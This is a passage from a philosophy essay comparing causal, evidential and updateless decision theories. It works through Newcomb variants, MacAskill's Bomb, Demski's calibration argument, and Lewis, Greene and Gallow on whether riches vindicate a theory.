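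Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. Before the forecast, though, a policy of taking Left even on seeing the bomb looks excellent. It saves $100 almost every time and goes wrong with probability 10⁻²⁴. It has the higher expected value unless burning to death is worse than losing

100 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁶ dollars.

An updateless agent that puts a lower price on its life takes Left and burns. MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic requirement to take the option that gives you most when you are certain what each option will give you.

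Bomb is also a problem for the reconciliation. Suppose you stand in front of the bomb and ask which disposition is best to have. The forecast has been made and there will be no more, so by your current beliefs the best disposition is to take Right. Taking Left is the best disposition only by the beliefs you would have had before the forecast. The same was true of transparent boxes, where ranking policies after seeing the million favoured taking both boxes.

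The question "which policy is best to have?" is unclear until we specify which beliefs the agent uses to answer it. An agent can judge either acts or policies, and it can judge them by its present beliefs or by earlier ones. MacAskill's global theory recommends the updateless policy only if the agent judges dispositions early enough or expects to gain from having the disposition later. Otherwise, the policy question has the same answer as the act question.

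MacAskill finds it unattractive to judge by earlier beliefs. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Going by your old beliefs seems to mean ordering avocado. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski answers that this compares the wrong policies, since "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "always order avocado" even by the old beliefs. That answer works for sandwiches because what you would have ordered with different tastes doesn't affect your lunch today, whereas in Bomb, what you would do on seeing a bomb affects whether there is one.

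### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski thinks the reconciliation depends on a poor definition of a decision problem. Someone who treats decision theory as advice starts with a "decision-point", which consists of an agent's beliefs and desires at some moment and the acts it can choose. A good theory gives good advice at that point, regardless of how the agent got there.

In the comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski objects that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way to put agents into it. In 2026, Demski expanded this objection into an argument for treating decision theory as design. On this view, a decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem takes a procedure, runs it, and returns what happened and the resulting utility. The problem can consult the procedure at several decision-points, including imaginary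 ones, but it can't read the procedure's source code. A good procedure gets high average utility in many such problems.

This definition lets us notice when a procedure doesn't fit a problem. In the kitten and parasite problem, 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people are said to pet the kitten. But causal agents would all pet it and evidential agents would all refrain, so the statistics would be false of a population made up entirely of either kind.

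| Everyone follows | Infected | Pet the kitten | Expected utility by the stated statistics | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 50% | 100% | −4 | −4 |
| Evidential decision theory | 50% | 0% | −2 | −5 |

This calculation assumes that an agent's theory has no effect on who gets infected. Evidential agents expect −2 because they think leaving the kitten alone makes infection less likely. But when everyone in the population reasons this way, leaving the kitten alone doesn't make infection less likely. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent false information about its situation and then blame its theory for the result.

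Demski therefore asks for problems to be calibrated, meaning that after each observation, the probabilities given to a procedure should match the actual frequencies when that procedure faces the problem. The parasite problem fails this test for causal agents. Transparent Newcomb passes it for any procedure, because the predictor can respond to whatever the procedure would do on seeing a full box. An agent that sees a full box correctly believes that it is full.

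If we score procedures by their average winnings in that problem, the one that leaves the $1,000 scores much higher. Demski concludes that the theories offer rival procedures for the same problem, rather than merely answering different questions, and that one procedure does better.

Requiring calibrated beliefs creates a difficulty for evidential decision theory even in the original problem, because an agent that is rightly certain to take one box can't condition on taking both. One remedy Demski likes is to assume that the agent's hand occasionally trembles, so that it takes the wrong action. But if the predictor foresees the agent's intention and not its trembles, a tremble gives no evidence about what is in the box. An agent with calibrated beliefs would then expect $1,000 more from taking both boxes, as did the agent that knew its own odds of one-boxing. Evidential decision theory keeps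 its usual answer only if the predictor foresees the trembles too or the agent compares policies.

A stricter kind of calibration also covers the occasions when the predictor merely imagines the agent. An agent that seems to see a full box must then allow that it may itself be only imagined. That possibility may give it a reason to leave the $1,000 even if it updates on everything it sees, as with a simulated agent in counterfactual mugging. Demski prefers the looser kind because it seems to allow more problems, but might come to think that the two are equally general. If so, updateful theories could handle these problems too, once the agent's beliefs describe its situation properly.

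Neither kind of calibration requires averaging over all the agents that enter the problem. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) considers only agents who already face MacAskill's bomb. Among those, causal and evidential agents lose $100 and functional agents die. Demski replies that a description of the bomb already implies other ways things could have gone, and that the score should include them. That rule is reasonable for someone choosing which procedure to install, but the person looking at the bomb has less reason to accept it.

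David Lewis objected that the tickle defence leaves out people who don't know themselves well, and the same objection applies to the demand for calibration. Demski answers that designers don't add flaws to an agent on purpose, but accepts that real agents can be badly calibrated and that learning doesn't always correct this.

### Decisions that work against each other

Demski's remaining argument would apply even if nobody designed the agent. When we recognise an agent in nature, we see many parts with a shared purpose. A shark's skin, for example, helps it swim, and its heart pumps blood. An agent's decisions should also serve a shared purpose, so advice that makes them work against each other is bad for the agent as a whole.

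An agent's decisions can be said to conflict if a different procedure would be at least as good judged from every decision point and better judged from some. Take an updateful agent that pays $900,000 for a contract to leave the $1,000 in the transparent box. When it sees the million, it leaves with $100,000. If it had refused the contract and left the $1,000 anyway, it would have had $1,000,000. The agent would have preferred that both when it signed and when it saw the million.

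The argument is weaker if there is no earlier choice. Suppose the agent makes its first choice after looking into the transparent boxes. If it sees a full box, it gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If it sees an empty box, it loses nothing by being disposed to take both boxes when the box is full, because it already knows that its box is empty. No alternative is better by the agent's estimate in both cases, so taking both boxes passes the test.

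Refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging also passes. Paying is worse for the agent whose coin landed tails and better for the agent whose coin landed heads. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse if it cares only about money in the actual world, and treats the result of the coin toss as bearing on what it should value. The argument supports paying only with the premise that both possible selves share one goal and should weigh their interests by one set of beliefs, which is most of what the updateless view was meant to establish.

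Demski also concedes that the updateless theory needs a prior. For any one calibrated problem, it identifies the best procedure, but no single procedure is best in all of them. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. The policy of paying is now worth

0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −89.90,

instead of the $4,950 it was worth with a fair coin. Once the agent knows that the coin has landed tails, its beliefs about what its $100 will buy are the same in both problems. An updateful agent needs nothing else and refuses both times. An updateless agent must also know how likely heads was.

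### Why aren't the two-boxers rich?

Demski's appeal to average score resembles the one-boxers' taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gives the standard answer, that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who say that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality.

Two-boxers would have a stronger case if everyone had to accept this, whatever their view of rationality. Lewis tries to show that evidentialists must accept it too, but finds that he can't. He imagines a reliable predictor that announces it will leave a million only for people who choose irrationally by evidential standards. Let d be the probability of a million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. With the standard payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value if d is above 0.001.

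| If d is | Evidentially irrational act | Who gets the million | d would then be about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Taking one box | One-boxers | 1 |
| Exactly 0.001 | Neither | Nobody | 0 |
| Above 0.001 | Taking both boxes | Two-boxers | −1 |

Every row is contradictory, so the predictor can't do what it announced. If the agent expects an act to bring a million, the act is good news, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Evidentialists can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could foreseeably reward what they consider irrational. Lewis calls the result a standoff.

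Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks evidentialists lose this advantage when the boxes are transparent, since people who leave the $1,000 can then put the same taunt to them. Lewis's proof doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the agent, when choosing, is nearly sure the forecast matches whatever it does. An agent that has seen the million no longer believes this if it takes both boxes.

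Greene compares the theories to experiments that differ in what they vary and what they hold fixed.

| What the experiment compares | What it holds fixed | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | The forecast and the contents | Take both | Take both |
| Acts | Only facts that the act is no evidence about | Take one | Take both |
| Decision theories | Whatever the agent's theory doesn't cause | Take one | Take one |

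Evidential decision theory is in the middle row. If average winnings alone justify one-boxing with an opaque box, it is hard to see why they wouldn't also justify it with transparent boxes. Greene concludes that evidentialists' success in the ordinary problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because that success doesn't generalise.

An evidentialist can reply that only some comparisons of wealth are fair. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. In an earlier game with transparent boxes, both found the main box empty, while Fred found a million in his and left the $1,000 behind. Erica thinks Fred chose badly, so Chloe asks why his riches aren't evidence of rationality. Erica answers that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice. She and Chloe had the same evidence about the opaque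 box, so it is fair to compare their winnings from it.

This answer is consistent, and it explains why an evidentialist can use the argument from riches only some of the time. Gallow's predictor is right 90% of the time, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. But Chloe can also object that this comparison is unfair, because the opaque box is full much more often for one-boxers. She would compare what each act earns over the long run at two-boxers' odds, with the opaque box full one time in ten. Taking one box then averages $100,000, which is $1,000 less than taking both.

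By Chloe's test, every available choice can be irrational. Suppose she must pick one of two doors, and an 80% accurate predictor has put $100 behind the door it thinks she won't pick. Whichever door she picks, she averages $20 and would have averaged $80 with the other. So the causal way of making wealth comparisons fair needs repair too, and Gallow has her try comparing probabilities of choosing each door instead of single choices.

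### Rewards for a disposition

A critic of all these arguments can grant that a disposition is worth having and still deny that the acts it produces are rational. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives the example of a blackmailer who threatens only people who would pay $100. It is better to be someone who wouldn't pay, but a person already facing the threat might still be sensible to pay $100 to avoid ruin. The essay adds that somebody could just as easily reward two-boxers, as the demon does in Newcomb's Revenge.

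Greene accepts that some rewards are irrelevant. If a demon killed everyone who follows causal decision theory, that would not count against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug would not show that the drug is ineffective. In a proper test, the rule for assigning rewards must not refer to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor rewards an expected act, whatever theory leads to it. Greene therefore rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality as such.

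But Greene's condition doesn't exclude a prize for people who would take both boxes in some other problem, because that prize isn't defined in terms of their theory either. Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower class of "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. This excludes the prize, although MacAskill points out that they can't define the class precisely. Even with a good definition, a critic could accept that the updateless policy earns more in every fair problem and still ask why an agent that has seen the million should follow it.

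Greene's approach offers little support to updateless evidentialists. Greene wants a theory to recommend one-boxing with an opaque box and smoking in the smoking lesion problem, since an agent's choice of theory doesn't cause the lesion. The evidential version of Meacham's cohesive rule doesn't recommend smoking. The causal version does, but it may recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it evaluates strategies using the agent's beliefs at a time so early that the agent doesn't know whether the prediction has been made. With a nearly perfect predictor, it recommends taking one box only if the agent assigns a probability above 0.001 to the prediction still being in the future. Greene finds none of the existing theories entirely satisfactory.

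In the smoking case, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* says that evidential agents end up better off because they smoke less and so are healthier on average. This depends on the unstated assumption that evidential agents are less likely to have the lesion. If the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory, evidential agents are just as ill as everyone else and miss the pleasure of smoking.

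### What the two sides would have to agree on

Without using the word "rational", everyone can agree that an agent who sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also agree that the policy of leaving the $1,000 was worth $979,010 more before the forecast, and that committing to it then would have been sensible if it was easy to do. If one person calls leaving the $1,000 a rational act and another calls it an irrational act from a good disposition, but both would leave the money, they disagree only about words.

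The disagreement between someone who judges acts and someone who judges policies isn't merely verbal if one would take the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and the other would leave it. A person can answer both questions but still has to choose whether to take the money. An accurate predictor responds to what the person would do, so a two-boxer who sincerely admires the one-boxing policy will usually find the opaque box empty.

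To settle that disagreement, the two sides would have to agree on whether to average over everyone who enters the problem or only those who have seen a full box. If they include everyone, they need a prior for how common each way of entering the problem is. They would also have to agree that whatever does best on that average should guide the agent's choice when it acts. Saying that the theories answer different questions doesn't settle any of these points.

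It also does not reconcile evidential and causal decision theory when the box is opaque, because both theories then evaluate the acts available now and recommend different ones.
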